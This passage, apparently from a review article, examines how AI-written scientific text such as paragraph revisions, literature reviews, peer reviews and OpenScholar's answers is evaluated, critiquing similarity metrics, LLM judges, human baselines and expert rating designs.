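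As a check, Jourdan and colleagues also scored the unedited original paragraph. It beat all six models on five of the six similarity metrics. Its BLEU score was 66, compared with 52 for the best model, and its ROUGE-L score was 78, compared with 70. The exception was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for grammar correction, on which at least one model scored higher.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore tend to favor revisions that change little, because authors who revise a paragraph usually keep most of its words, so the original already overlaps heavily with the reference. A model's change raises its score only if the authors made the same change, and otherwise lowers it. ROUGE-L scores had a correlation of 0.59 with how close a revision stayed to the original, measured by the number of single-character edits between them. The correlation for BERTScore was 0.57.

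This penalty distorted the ranking of the models. CoEdIT-XL mostly corrected grammar and typos, and sometimes deleted far too much. BLEU ranked it second of the six models, ahead of GPT-4o, but the researchers preferred its revision in only 3% of its comparisons, against 58% for GPT-4o. Mistral 7B changed the text most and had by far the lowest BLEU score, 28 against 50 for CoEdIT-XL. When the researchers compared these two directly, they preferred Mistral's version 74 times and CoEdIT's 7 times.

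Metrics that need no reference text don't necessarily agree with human judges. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) describes an earlier test in which people judged whether human revisions had improved a text. Automatic measures of fluency, coherence, readability and content preservation all correlated poorly with their judgments.

Jourdan and colleagues tried several alternatives. The table shows how often each matched the researchers' judgment that one revision was better or that the two were tied.

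| Method | What it compares the revision with | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges choosing between two revisions | Original and instruction | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| ParaPLUIE | Original | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| GLEU | Original and reference | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| SARI | Original and reference | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| LLM judges marking each revision out of 5 | Original and instruction | 0.44 | 0.18 |
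| ROUGE-L | Reference | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Random choice | Nothing | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The random baseline is a third because there are three possible verdicts, including a tie, but this makes ROUGE-L look better than it is. The researchers declared a tie in only 15% of cases, so picking one of the two revisions at random would be right about 43% of the time. ROUGE-L does slightly worse than that, and BERTScore does barely better. The LLM judges that gave marks have low accuracy because they often gave both revisions the same mark.

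Asking language models to choose between the two revisions matched human judgments best, but the agreement was still low, with a kappa of 0.25. The researchers did not agree with each other much more closely, with a kappa of 0.33 on the pairs that two of them compared.

How well each method worked depended on why one revision was better. In 530 pairs, only one revision followed the instruction, and the LLM judges picked the right one 82% of the time. They were given the instruction, which the metrics don't use. In 214 pairs, both revisions followed the instruction but only one was acceptable, and the similarity metrics did better than the LLM judges. Jourdan and colleagues think this is because the reference shows what the authors wanted. The LLM judges made little use of the reference, as their accuracy was the same with and without it. In the remaining 575 pairs with a preference, both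 revisions were acceptable, the choice was largely a matter of taste, and no method did well.

Agreement with human judges also depended on the type of revision. When the instruction was to delete an idea, GLEU and SARI (a metric from text simplification) did as well as the LLM judges or better. Both compare the revision with the original as well as the reference, so they can detect whether the right passage was deleted. For light rewriting and shortening, where the meaning should stay the same, ParaPLUIE was a good substitute for the LLM judges. Its score is based on the probabilities a small language model gives to "yes" and "no" when prompted whether one text paraphrases the other. Scoring the whole dataset took 11 minutes with ParaPLUIE and 82 minutes with the same model as a judge.

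Jourdan and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid in which a small LLM judge checks that the revision follows the instruction, ParaPLUIE checks its meaning, and SARI or GLEU decides between revisions that pass. This is plausible, since the methods fail on different pairs. But they didn't test a combined score, and they sorted the pairs by difficulty using the researchers' own answers, which a working hybrid would have to do automatically. The LLM judges also had a bias, opposite to ROUGE's. They favored Mistral 7B, which edited most heavily, much more than the researchers did. One judge chose its revisions in 73% of comparisons, against 43% for the researchers.

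### Short answers about plants

In one study, automatic metrics agreed only weakly with an expert's ratings even on question answering, which seems like an easier case because a question about the colour of a leaf has a definite answer. Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested a French-language system that answers questions about botanical descriptions. One biodiversity expert rated 100 of its answers from 1 to 5. The expert's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.22 with BLEU, 0.29 with ROUGE-L and 0.32 with BERTScore. No metric had a correlation above 0.11 with the expert's ratings for correct use of botanical terms.

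Two examples show how the metrics went wrong. When asked about the colour of the hairs on the underside of the leaflets, the system answered that they were white, dense and semi-erect. The reference gave only the colour, white. The expert gave the answer full marks, but its BLEU score was 1.7 out of 100 because most of its words do not occur in the reference. In the other example, the reference included information that the question did not ask for. The question was about the base of the leaves, which the system correctly described as wedge-shaped, but the answer lost points because the reference also described the tip.

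Nainia and colleagues also warn that wrong answers can get high scores. This follows from the formulas, but their worked examples don't show it. The nearest case is a list of plant organs that omitted one item and still had a BERTScore of 0.96. The system's answers averaged 4.74 out of 5 for accuracy, so the correlations depend on a few poor answers and are a weak test of whether a metric can distinguish good answers from bad. Only one expert rated the answers, so there is no way to know how far another would have agreed.

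### Comparing a summary with its sources

ROUGE and BERTScore did better in one recent medical study, *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025). GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mistral 7B summarised the studies behind Cochrane reviews, and the metrics compared each summary with the source documents instead of a human summary. Two experts compared each summary with ten of the source abstracts and rated how accurately it reflected each abstract's main claim. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.59 with these factuality ratings, and BERTScore had 0.56.

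Surprisingly, three measures designed to detect factual errors did worse, correlating weakly with the experts' ratings. One was FIZZ, which splits a summary into single facts and tests whether the sources imply each one. The others were a similar method and GPT-4 when asked to score faithfulness.

The way the experts rated factuality probably explains much of this. They checked the summary against ten abstracts chosen at random, and a summary that leaves out an abstract's main claim can hardly reflect it accurately. Their coverage and factuality ratings rank the study's seven kinds of text in nearly the same order (rho = 0.96). The version of ROUGE that Hsu and colleagues used measures only recall, so it rises when a summary covers more of its sources. FIZZ checks only what the summary says. A short summary with three correct facts would score well on FIZZ but get low ratings from these experts.

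The result therefore supports using ROUGE as a rough measure of how much of the source material a summary covers. It is weaker evidence that ROUGE can detect false statements. The result is also based on 27 topics and two raters. The paper reports weighted kappas of 0.52 and 0.69 for the raters' agreement on coverage and factuality, but is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which.

In a separate set of pairwise comparisons, the experts tended to prefer clearly written summaries. Their overall preferences were unrelated to the summaries' coverage and factuality.

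### Peer reviews that restate the paper

Scoring a text by its similarity to a source can also reward the wrong thing. A summary should stay close to its source, but a peer reviewer is supposed to add something the paper's authors missed. For *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected 6,495 human reviews of 1,683 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, and had five language models review the same papers. They converted each part of a review and each section of the paper into an embedding, then measured the cosine similarity between them.

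In both human and machine reviews, the parts that summarise the paper and list its strengths were more similar to the paper than the parts that list weaknesses and ask questions. Summaries and strengths mostly repeat what the paper says about itself. To criticise a paper, a reviewer often has to bring in a method that the authors didn't try or a result they didn't mention, which lowers the similarity. In the human reviews from ICLR 2025, the weaknesses contained 69 scientific terms from outside the paper for every 100 that also appeared in it, compared with 41 for every 100 in the summaries.

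A high similarity score partly reflects how much a review restates the paper, which language models tend to do. For the best ICLR 2025 papers, GPT-4o named 16% more scientific terms than human reviewers when it described strengths, but 59% fewer when it described weaknesses. Counting terms is a crude way to measure criticism, and Li and colleagues did not base these comparisons on expert ratings of the reviews. Still, the counts seem to reflect criticism to some extent, because human reviewers named 50% more terms when describing the weaknesses of poor papers than those of good ones. GPT-4o named only 6% more.

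## The human-written text as the standard

A similarity score depends on the human text as much as on the formula. Some evaluators commission this text from researchers, while others use already published text, such as a paper's related-work section or the reference list of a survey (a review article covering a whole research area).

### Commissioned and published texts

An evaluator who commissions a text knows who wrote it, how long it took and which tools the writer could use, but commissioning is expensive. Asai and colleagues built the ScholarQABench benchmark to test OpenScholar. They collected 2,759 questions in biomedicine and neuroscience for it but no answers, because expert time cost too much. The evaluator also has to assume that people try as hard for a study as they would for a publication.

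Published texts are plentiful, and their authors have a reputation to protect, but they wrote for their own purposes. A related-work section, for example, has to show what is new about one paper. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling the CREW*, treat such sections as the gold standard. Their language-model agents receive a paper's title, abstract and a list of possible references, and during training they earn rewards for drafts that resemble the published section. This assumes that a title and abstract are enough to determine what the section should contain. Some tests of novelty go further and use the research question behind a published paper as the standard.

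A published text can also serve as a human baseline. For *SurveyGen* (2025), three second-year doctoral students compared 15 generated surveys with their published counterparts, without knowing which was which.

### The ScholarQABench answers

Twelve doctoral students and postdocs at American institutions wrote the 108 human answers. All had at least three years of research experience and several publications. Their questions had to concern recent literature. They could use Google and academic search engines, but not language models.

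Each writer started a stopwatch before reading the question, so the 57-minute average includes the search for papers. In physics the average was well over an hour. For every citation, the writers had to supply the title, a link, a database number and the paragraph that supported their statement. These details make the answers easy to check, but each extra citation takes a person a lot of work and software almost none.

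Asai and colleagues wanted human-written answers because model-written ones may contain invented facts and, when used as references, can bias scores towards other models from the same family.

### The ScholarQABench rubrics

Another 100 questions, all in computer science, have rubrics instead of answers. Experts with doctorates listed the "key ingredients" of a good answer, 4.4 per question on average, and marked each as a must-have or nice-to-have. They first searched the literature for about 40 minutes without language models, then read answers from four language-model services and could revise their lists.

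An LLM judge scores each answer against the rubric. General criteria (length, expertise, citations and excerpts from sources) make up 40% of the score and the ingredients make up 60%, with must-haves counting double. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the score is

$$S = 0.4\,G + 0.6\,\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j}{2M + N}$$

where $G$ is the general score, and $m_i$ and $n_j$ are the scores for the $M$ must-haves and $N$ nice-to-haves, all between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric has three must-haves and two nice-to-haves. An answer that meets the general criteria in full but omits one must-have gets $0.4 + 0.6 \times 6/8 = 0.85$. An answer with none of the ingredients could still get 0.4. Asai and colleagues say that they chose the weights heuristically.

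To test how much the score depends on who wrote the rubric, two annotators wrote separate rubrics for ten questions. The four services' answers were scored with both rubrics. The average Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.793 with the general criteria and 0.595 without them.

The lower figure, 0.595, better measures whether two experts want the same content. The general criteria are the same in both rubrics, so including them raises the correlation. If the general scores varied as much as the ingredient scores and were unrelated to them, adding them would raise the correlation from 0.595 to about 0.72, even though the experts agreed no more about content. The 0.595 is still uncertain because it rests on only four answers per question. The annotators had also read those answers before they finished their rubrics, which may have made their lists more alike.

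Asai and colleagues also admit that the rubrics often reward background, elaboration and a discussion of challenges that the question doesn't strictly require. Language models supply background easily, which gives them an advantage over a system that just answers the question. A developer could also prompt a system to include such material and raise its score without improving its answers. The instructions may have contributed to the problem, since their sample ingredient requires definitions near the beginning of the answer, and so may the machine answers that the annotators read.

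Both sets date from 2024, and Asai and colleagues advise later users to ignore papers published after the experts did their work. Under a rubric written in July 2024, a newer system gets no credit for citing a decisive paper from 2025.

### Published surveys as answer keys

Benchmarks for literature reviews usually avoid the cost of commissioning by treating published surveys as the answer key. The simplest score is the recall of references. *SurGE* (2025) defines it as

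$$R = \frac{|R_{\text{human}} \cap R_{\text{machine}}|}{|R_{\text{human}}|}$$

If a human-written survey cites 150 papers and the machine-written one cites 45 of them, recall is 0.30. *SurGE* treats the human list as the best available proxy for a field's core literature because the surveys it uses are peer-reviewed and highly cited, but it doesn't assume that the list is complete.

The human-written survey chosen as the standard may be a poor one, so *SurveyG* (2025) recruited 20 experts to select one for each of ten topics. The experts considered coverage, structure, recency and citation counts, then picked the references that a survey on the topic should include. The same experts later judged the generated surveys, so their preferences shaped both the standard and the human ratings.

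*Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2024) uses 1,105 articles from *Annual Reviews*, whose journals invite experts to review their fields. In one task, five language models without search received an article's title and keywords and had to name the ten most relevant studies. Tang and colleagues report a "recall" of 24% for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As they describe the calculation, this is the share of the model's ten suggestions that also appear in the article's reference list. Recall usually means the share of the reference list that the model finds, which would be much lower, because ten suggestions can cover at most a tenth of a list of 100.

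The software found 52% of Claude's suggestions in an academic database, so about five of every ten were apparently real. Between two and three of those five were in the article. The other real papers count as misses in this score, as do invented ones. An invented title can count as a hit, because the software accepts a reference with the wrong title if three other details match, such as the journal, year and volume.

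In another task, the models wrote reviews of about 1,000 words. GPT-4 extracted ten key points from each human article, and GPT-4o checked how many of them the machine review contained. Claude's reviews contained 62% of the key points. But for this task the models also received the article's abstract, which normally summarises the key points, so some of the 62% may come from restating the prompt.

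Go, Ly and colleagues (2025), in *LiRA*, compared headings and technical terms as well. Their entity recall is the share of the named entities in the human review, such as methods or materials, that the machine review also mentions. Heading soft recall compares the outlines and gives credit for similar wording. Its software measures the size of a set of headings $S$ so that near-duplicates count as roughly one:

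$$c(S) = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sum_j \text{sim}(S_i, S_j)}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{c(G) + c(P) - c(G \cup P)}{c(G)}$$

Here $G$ is the human outline, $P$ is the machine outline and sim is cosine similarity. Suppose the human headings are "Datasets" and "Applications", the machine's are "Datasets" and "History", and different headings have a similarity of 0. Each outline has size 2. The combined set has size 3 because the two copies of "Datasets" count as half each, so recall is $(2 + 2 - 3)/2 = 0.5$.

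These scores favour long texts. A rival system, AutoSurvey, had an entity recall of 0.34 on computer science reviews, compared with 0.27 for LiRA, but its reviews averaged 50,000 tokens and LiRA's averaged 22,000. The scores may also be insensitive to which papers a review discusses. In the main tests, every system received the references of the human review. When Go and colleagues gave LiRA papers from a search engine instead, heading recall fell only from 0.257 to 0.251 and entity recall from 0.170 to 0.152. They take this as a sign that LiRA works well with ordinary search results, but insensitive scores would also explain it.

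### When a missing reference is an error

Reference recall counts every missing reference equally. Leaving the largest trial out of a survey of vaccine trials is a serious gap, but it lowers the score no more than citing a different textbook for the same definition.

In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), an LLM judge assessed 9,204 human-selected references from 250 papers and found that 48.6% had no clear topical relevance to the paper citing them. The share was 12% to 14% in lists of the same length from the best automatic rankers. The less relevant human references aren't necessarily mistakes, since authors have good reasons to cite the software they used or a standard algorithm whose abstract has nothing to do with their topic. The comparison also favors the rankers, because they select papers for relevance. But a system that searches by topic is unlikely to find such references,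 and each one it misses lowers its recall.

Chance also plays a large part in which papers an author cites. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) compares human and model bibliographies on a shared panel of papers. A human and a model bibliography had about three papers in common on average, as many as random selection would produce, while the models overlapped with each other at about twice the chance rate. Human preferences for particular papers were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.03 between the two halves of the prompts, compared with at least 0.86 for every model. Low recall against human bibliographies is therefore weak evidence that a system has missed anything essential.

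Two benchmarks include measures meant to correct for this. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) uses a language-model program to separate the essential citations in a related-work section from the rest, and finds that many sections contain a large number of non-essential ones. This correction depends on the model's classification of which citations are essential. *RWGBench* (2026) adds a soft recall metric that gives partial credit for a paper on the same topic as the one the authors cited, so a minor paper can receive credit in place of the landmark study on that topic.

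Similarity to a human survey doesn't guarantee sound citations either. In the tests for *InsightRAG* (2026), a plain language model wrote passages more similar to the human survey than the specialised system's, but its citations supported far fewer of its claims.

### Memorised texts and model-assisted authors

Tang and colleagues used articles published in 2023 and tested models released later, so the models may have been trained on the articles they were scored against. They acknowledge this, but argue that the scores were poor anyway and would have been even lower without any overlap. That is a fair defence of their conclusion that these models were unreliable at producing references, but not of the ranking of the five models, because one may have memorised more of the articles than another.

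The references that the models got right were mostly to highly cited papers. Claude's averaged between 652 and 1,984 citations, depending on the discipline. Tang and colleagues suggest that models reproduce such papers more accurately because they appear so often online. They report correlations of 0.40 and 0.51 between citation counts and accuracy for two models, but these are based on only six disciplines, too few to establish the link. If they are right, a model that has memorized the best-known entries in a survey's reference list can score fairly well against that list.

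When experts first write commissioned answers, no existing model has been trained on them. But Asai and colleagues put the answers they commissioned online, so newer models may have been.

Recent publications are less likely to be in a model's training data, but their authors are more likely to have used a model to write them. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) warns of preprint surveys with near-identical phrasing and references that nobody can find. If such a survey is used as the human reference, the score measures how closely the evaluated text resembles another model's writing.

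Nobody knows how many authors have a model write their prose. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes GhostCite, an audit of 56,381 papers that confirmed 739 invalid citations among about 2.2 million, or roughly one in 3,000. Invalid citations therefore seem rare, but model-written prose could still be common, because it can have valid citations. An evaluator could use only texts from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, but models are most likely to have memorised those texts. Commissioning new texts avoids both problems if the writers don't use models.

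### Limits on the human writers

The ScholarQABench writers spent an hour on each answer, far less than an invited review article takes. Their answers were also short. The 2024 preprint gives an average of about 290 words, while Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* gives a figure of 424 from the version published in *Nature*, compared with 706 and 1,447 for OpenScholar's answers. When Asai and colleagues shortened the machine answers to a similar length, experts often commented that both the human and the machine answers needed more detail. The writers might well have provided it with more time.

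Excerpting a published text can also weaken it. Go and colleagues showed three experts 30 pairs of excerpts, each with its review's title and outline, and the experts favoured LiRA's excerpts over the human-written ones. In the example printed in the paper, the human review covers errors in spatial data "with special reference to urban and hydrological modelling". The expert marked its excerpt down for not discussing those two kinds of modelling, although the outline lists whole sections on both. The machine review had a broader title, which gave readers less reason to expect specific topics in its excerpt.

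Sometimes the limits put the model at a disadvantage instead. Tang and colleagues allowed their models ten references and about 1,000 words, then compared the output with full-length articles by invited experts.

### What "better than human" can mean

An imperfect human baseline still supports a claim about how the writers who produced it perform under the conditions they were given. Those conditions may even be realistic, since a researcher with a question about the literature often has only an hour to spend on it. The claim becomes misleading when it is stated without the conditions.

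"Better than human" might mean better than a typical answer by ScholarQABench's writers, better than the best answer an expert could write in a week, or better than an answer by a researcher who also uses a language model. The benchmark provides evidence only for the first. It has one human answer per question, so it can't show how much better a second expert might have done, and its writers couldn't use the tools that many researchers now use daily.

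The headlines about OpenScholar leave most of this out. "Outperforms PhDs on literature reviews" suggests full-length reviews by people with doctorates, but the texts were answers of a few hundred words, and many of the writers were still students. The University of Washington's *OpenScholar matches human experts in synthesizing and citing scientific research* reports that scientists preferred the system's answers 51% of the time. Asai and colleagues also recorded ties, and this version of OpenScholar lost only 37% of its comparisons. "Matches" therefore understates the result against these twelve writers, and "human experts" makes it sound much more general than it is. Nature Asia (2026) is more careful, attributing the less helpful answers to "expert annotators" and adding the researchers' warning that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

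An accurate version would be: "In 70% of comparisons, experts preferred answers by OpenScholar with GPT-4o to answers that twelve doctoral students and postdocs wrote in 2024, in about an hour each and without language models." This is long for a headline, but leaving out the hour or the ban on language models would change how readers understand the result. Claims based on answer keys need the same care. A reference recall of 0.30 means that a system cited 30% of the papers cited in one survey, not that it found 30% of the relevant literature.

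## Expert ratings and blind comparisons

Comparing a machine text with a human-written reference shows how similar the two are. To judge the machine text's quality, evaluators ask subject experts to rate it, often alongside a human baseline and without revealing which is which. Researchers also test metrics and LLM judges against these ratings, so flaws in the ratings carry over to the metrics and judges.

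### Design choices

Many physicists can tell whether an answer about superconductors is clear, but only a few specialists know which of the experiments it cites later turned out to be misleading. Specialists have little time, so many studies recruit raters from among researchers in the wider field, who can judge clarity and relevance but are more likely to miss subtle errors.

Most evaluators then hide who wrote each text, which is called blinding, so that raters don't score a text higher or lower because a machine wrote it. Blinding fails if raters can still tell who wrote the text, and formatting alone can be enough. In the OpenScholar preprint, one machine answer puts double asterisks around its key terms, as chatbots do for bold type, while the human answer next to it does not.

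Raters can score each text or choose the better of two. Scores depend on how strict the rater is, so one expert's 3 may be another's 4. A pairwise preference avoids this problem because the same person judges both texts, but it doesn't show whether either text is good.

Evaluators also need a rule for counting ties. Experts who compared answers from the smaller version of OpenScholar with human answers preferred the model's answer in 51% of cases and the human's in 37%, and called a tie in 12%. An evaluator could correctly report the model's result as 51% (wins only), 57% (each tie counts as half a win), 58% (ties left out) or 63% ("at least as good").

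Finally, the evaluator decides how long raters spend on each text and how many raters see it. The time available limits what they can check. With only one rater per text, nobody can tell how much a verdict reflects that person's taste.

### The OpenScholar comparison

Sixteen scientists rated the answers in the study by Asai and colleagues. Twelve of them had also written human answers, but nobody rated answers to their own questions. For each of the 108 questions, raters saw the human answer and a machine answer, marked both from 1 to 5 for organisation, coverage and relevance, and said which they preferred. One to three experts judged each pair, depending on who was available.

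The comparison covered GPT-4o without search, OpenScholar with its own small model, and OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Numbers in brackets are each system's score minus the human answers' score in the same comparison.

| System | Average words | Won | Tied | Lost | Organisation | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 281 | 32% | 14% | 54% | 4.63 (+0.4) | 4.06 (−0.2) | 4.50 (−0.1) |
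| OpenScholar, small model | 579 | 51% | 12% | 37% | 3.82 (−0.3) | 4.30 (+0.7) | 4.00 (−0.4) |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 716 | 70% | 7% | 23% | 4.47 (+0.8) | 4.38 (+0.9) | 4.30 (0.0) |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The University of Washington gave the same win rates when the study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

If we leave out ties and count each question once, experts preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human writers in 75% of the remaining comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 84%, so the 70% is a clear win. They preferred the small model in 58%, with an interval of 48% to 68%, so its lead could be due to chance.

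When several experts rated the same pair, their agreement was 0.68, or 0.70 with ties merged. Asai and colleagues don't name the statistic. If it is the plain share of matching verdicts, chance would produce agreement of about 0.42, given how often experts chose each verdict across the three systems. Kappa would then be about 0.45, which would be moderate agreement by the usual labels and higher than the 0.33 among the researchers who compared revised paragraphs for Jourdan and colleagues.

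Coverage seems to have decided many of the comparisons. Asai and colleagues analysed 59 of the experts' written explanations, and 29% mentioned coverage, 23% relevance, 12% organisation and 9% citations. One expert preferred OpenScholar's answer on how to cool levitated nanoparticles because it gave more detail from more papers, but complained that it cited theoretical papers when it introduced experimental techniques.

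Experts compared all three systems with the same 108 human answers, but their marks for the human answers varied with the system. They rated 84% of the human answers useful when these appeared beside GPT-4o's, but only 58% beside those of OpenScholar with GPT-4o. The human answers' coverage mark also fell, from about 4.3 to 3.5. A thorough answer may make the one beside it look less complete, or stricter experts may have happened to rate the OpenScholar pairs. Either way, a coverage mark of 3.5 is hard to interpret without knowing which system's answer was beside it.

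### Length, fluency and rating time

Asai and colleagues took the GPT-4o version's answers to 50 questions and cut them to roughly the length of the human answers. Experts still preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that experts picked the longer text. But the 75% combines wins and ties, so some of the earlier wins may have become ties. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. Shortening a long answer also differs from writing a short one, because GPT-4o could pick the best material from a 716-word draft and polish the prose again, and the human writers had no such second round.

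The shortened answers scored 4.6 for both coverage and relevance, while the full-length answers over the whole set scored 4.4 for coverage and 4.3 for relevance. Cutting a text in half can't add coverage, so either the 50 questions were easier to score well on, their raters were more generous, or the coverage score partly reflects something else, such as how easily an expert can find the main points.

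Asai and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the small model. Experts rated its answers below the human ones for organisation and relevance, and above them only for coverage. Its answers were twice as long as the human ones, so length could still explain why experts preferred them more often than not.

GPT-4o without search wrote answers about as long as the human ones, and experts gave them the highest organisation mark of the three systems. The experts still preferred the human answer in 54% of comparisons, so good organisation alone did not make up for thinner content.

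Raters spent about five minutes on each comparison, enough time to read both answers but not to look up their citations. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have paid more attention to the overall writing than to factual correctness or citation accuracy, which the study measured separately. The ratings of GPT-4o without search suggest they did. Experts rated 70% of its answers useful (at least 4 out of 5), even though hardly any of its citations supported the statements they were attached to. The rubric describes a 4 as an answer with "a great set of papers highly related to my question".

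Factual errors can be just as hard to notice. One question was whether microcapsules can cross the blood–brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. OpenScholar's answer was that alginate capsules 100 to 200 micrometres across can bypass it. The human writer's answer was that particles of 10 to 100 nanometres, at least a thousand times smaller, are the most effective for delivering drugs to the brain. A rater who doesn't work on drug delivery would have to read the cited papers to check OpenScholar's claim.

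### Rating criticisms one at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave their experts more time and narrower questions. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose original manuscripts and human peer reviews are public. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts. The researchers then split all the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms.

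Forty-five scientists, each matched to the paper's subfield, rated these criticisms in up to three steps. They decided whether a criticism was correct, if so, how significant it was, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The work took 469 hours, or about seven minutes per rating of a single criticism, whereas the OpenScholar raters spent five minutes on two whole answers.

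For each paper, the scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer. In the table, significance is scored from 0 to 2, and the last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
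| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. A single quality score would have hidden these opposing differences. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer, and the other two models were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer.

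Because the combined measure is a share, it favours short reviews. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers could write as many as they liked. In absolute numbers, 544 ratings of the best human reviewers' criticisms met all three conditions, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An author who wants as many good comments as possible would get more of them from the best human reviewer, at least under this limit.

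The scientists' overall verdicts were also less favourable to the models than the 60% figure. They judged GPT-5.2's whole review at least as good as the best human one in 49% of cases, and the other two models' reviews in just over 30%. Kim and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 leads on both measures. But the verdicts are also consistent with the difference in the number of criticisms, since a review can have better criticisms on average and still leave out too much.

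The scientists who rated the reviews could probably tell which ones came from a model. The AI reviews followed a fixed format of claims and quotations with comments, and a closing survey asked the scientists which AI reviewers equalled the human ones. A scientist who distrusts AI may have looked harder for mistakes in its criticisms.

A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms. The two raters agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28, because they called most criticisms correct and would have agreed on about 80% by chance. If both used the label "incorrect" equally often, then when one called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which stays high when one label dominates and gives 0.82. Kappa is the better guide for readers who want to know which criticisms are false. The averages over 82 papers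 are more trustworthy than the ratings of single criticisms, though GPT-5.2's deficit in correctness is only just significant (p = 0.046).

Matching raters to subfields seems to have been useful. Most of the models' false criticisms arose because the models didn't know a subfield's methods well enough, lost track of material spread over long papers and supplements, or exaggerated minor problems. A general reader could easily mistake an error about methods for a valid objection. All 82 papers were eventually published, however, so the study can't show whether AI reviewers would recognise a paper that should be rejected.

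### Whole manuscripts

Full papers take much longer to judge, so comparisons tend to be small. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had ten experts rate 20 manuscripts without knowing who wrote them. Some came from the researchers' automated system, which proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The others were human-written papers from the MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM conferences. All were about grading diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, so none had the advantage of a more interesting topic.

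The experts rated novelty, reproducibility, coherence, clarity and coverage from 1 to 5. The machine manuscripts did about as well as the human ones except on coverage, where they scored 3.44 and the human ones scored 3.68. Wu and colleagues think this is because the system concentrated on new methods and used fewer datasets and fewer comparisons with existing methods.

The study used twenty manuscripts from four sources, or five per source if they were split evenly. The standard deviations for coverage (0.67 and 0.68) are almost three times the gap. A study this small could easily miss a real difference, so its finding that the manuscripts are "comparable" is weak evidence that they are equally good. The experts also saw only the text, so they could judge whether a manuscript explained its method well enough for others to repeat it, but not whether repeating it would produce the same numbers.

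The machine manuscripts' mean score of 4.60 came from an AI reviewer, but it is easy to mistake for an expert rating because the paper's introduction gives it directly after describing the ten experts. The scale follows the criteria of the machine-learning conference ICLR, so it probably runs to 10, not 5. The claim that the manuscripts consistently surpass those from ISBI and BIBM also seems to rest mainly on the AI reviewer's scores, since Wu and colleagues describe the experts' scores only as broadly in line with those of the human papers.

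### Answers that only specialists can judge

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) used raters with much deeper knowledge. A panel of 12 experts wrote 67 questions about their field, cuprates, which are copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Six AI systems answered the questions in December 2024. Nine experts then graded the answers as good, OK or bad for balance, completeness, brevity and evidence, without knowing which system had written each one.

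NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents its user supplies, did best on completeness, evidence and balance. It had access to 1,726 experimental papers on the subject, while four other systems relied on their training and web search. The sixth system, which the researchers built, searched the same papers with a simpler method, and its text answers were worse than NotebookLM's.

The experts' comments describe failures in answers that a physicist from another field would probably have found well organised and well sourced. One question asked for evidence of a quantum critical point, a phase transition at absolute zero that may explain some of the materials' odd behaviour. The panel was looking for ten kinds of evidence, and even the best answers covered only a few. The systems missed relevant papers in their own database because the term "quantum critical point" does not appear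 in them. Another answer cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in some cuprates, but not the later work that revised it.

The specialists concluded that the systems fell well short of what a serious scholar needs. They judged the systems against their own expectations because the study had no human baseline, so it can't show whether a physicist who spent an hour on the task would have done better. Current systems may not make the same mistakes.

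### Can readers recognise machine text?

Blind comparisons assume that raters can't tell which text a machine wrote. *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023), an early test, cast some doubt on this. ChatGPT wrote medical abstracts from the titles of published papers, and blinded reviewers recognised 68% of these abstracts as machine-written but also mistook 14% of the real ones for machine text.

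Other academic readers did worse. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a survey in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction did no better than chance at guessing whether a human or a model had written an abstract. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, covers a 2025 study by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. It also lists a study in which eight experienced reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery struggled to tell machine-written abstracts from human ones.

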